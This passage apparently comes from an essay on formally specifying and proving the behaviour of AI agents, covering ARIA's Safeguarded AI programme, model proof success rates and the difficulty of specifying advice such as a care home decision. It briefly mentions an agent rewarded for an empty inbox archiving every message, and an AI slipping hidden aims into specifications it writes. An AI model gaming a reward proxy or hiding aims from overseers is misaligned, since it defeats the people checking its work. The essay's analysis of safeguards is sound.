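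The same questions work less well for the care home decision. The mother may say that safety matters more than staying in her own home, then change her mind after visiting the care home. A specification based on her first answer would then be wrong, even though the assistant recorded that answer accurately.

Another option is to write the specification in logic but use a neural network to determine what its terms refer to. Dalrymple and colleagues place this at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 would cover everything people might want in every context. A proof could then show that the agent answered every message the network had labelled urgent, but not that the labels were right. They also warn that a measure that normally tracks a goal can stop tracking it once a system optimises for it. For example, an agent rewarded for an empty inbox could archive every message.

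Models are getting better at the proofs. In Yang and colleagues' test of the experts' specifications, GPT-4o completed the proofs for 12 problems, GPT-5 for 27 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 50. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but had doubts about modelling and specification, where there is less evidence of progress. Dantas and colleagues rank translating requirements without losing their meaning among the most important open problems. They also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so current success rates are a poor basis for a forecast.

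Ammann wants AI to help human experts with models and specifications but not to replace the experts, because full automation would let the AI introduce its mistakes or hidden aims into the specification. This is sensible for a power grid, where a few experts can spend months on one model. People who ask a chatbot for advice have no such experts, so they would have to check the specification themselves or trust the AI that wrote it.

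### What ARIA's programme could change

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is developing tools for this kind of work, though not for general assistants. In the November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said the toolkit should cover software, hardware, systems of several agents and "more informal knowledge". Informal knowledge could eventually matter for advice, but the applications named since then are more technical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. HASH, which leads the programme's work on interaction, is studying how people and AI agents can write and audit formal specifications together.

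ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) is a call for proposals. If the projects funded under it succeed, far more software will have a written specification and a proof. That would raise *a* for code, but *p* would stay much the same for code and wouldn't change at all for the care home.

The programme could still raise the share indirectly, by changing what people ask for. The thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The original toolkit supplied most of the specification. If agents become most dependable on work like this, companies will probably give them more of it, and it will make up a larger share of use. Agents are also spreading to legal and sales departments, where conditions are harder to write, so the overall share that can be specified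 could rise or fall.
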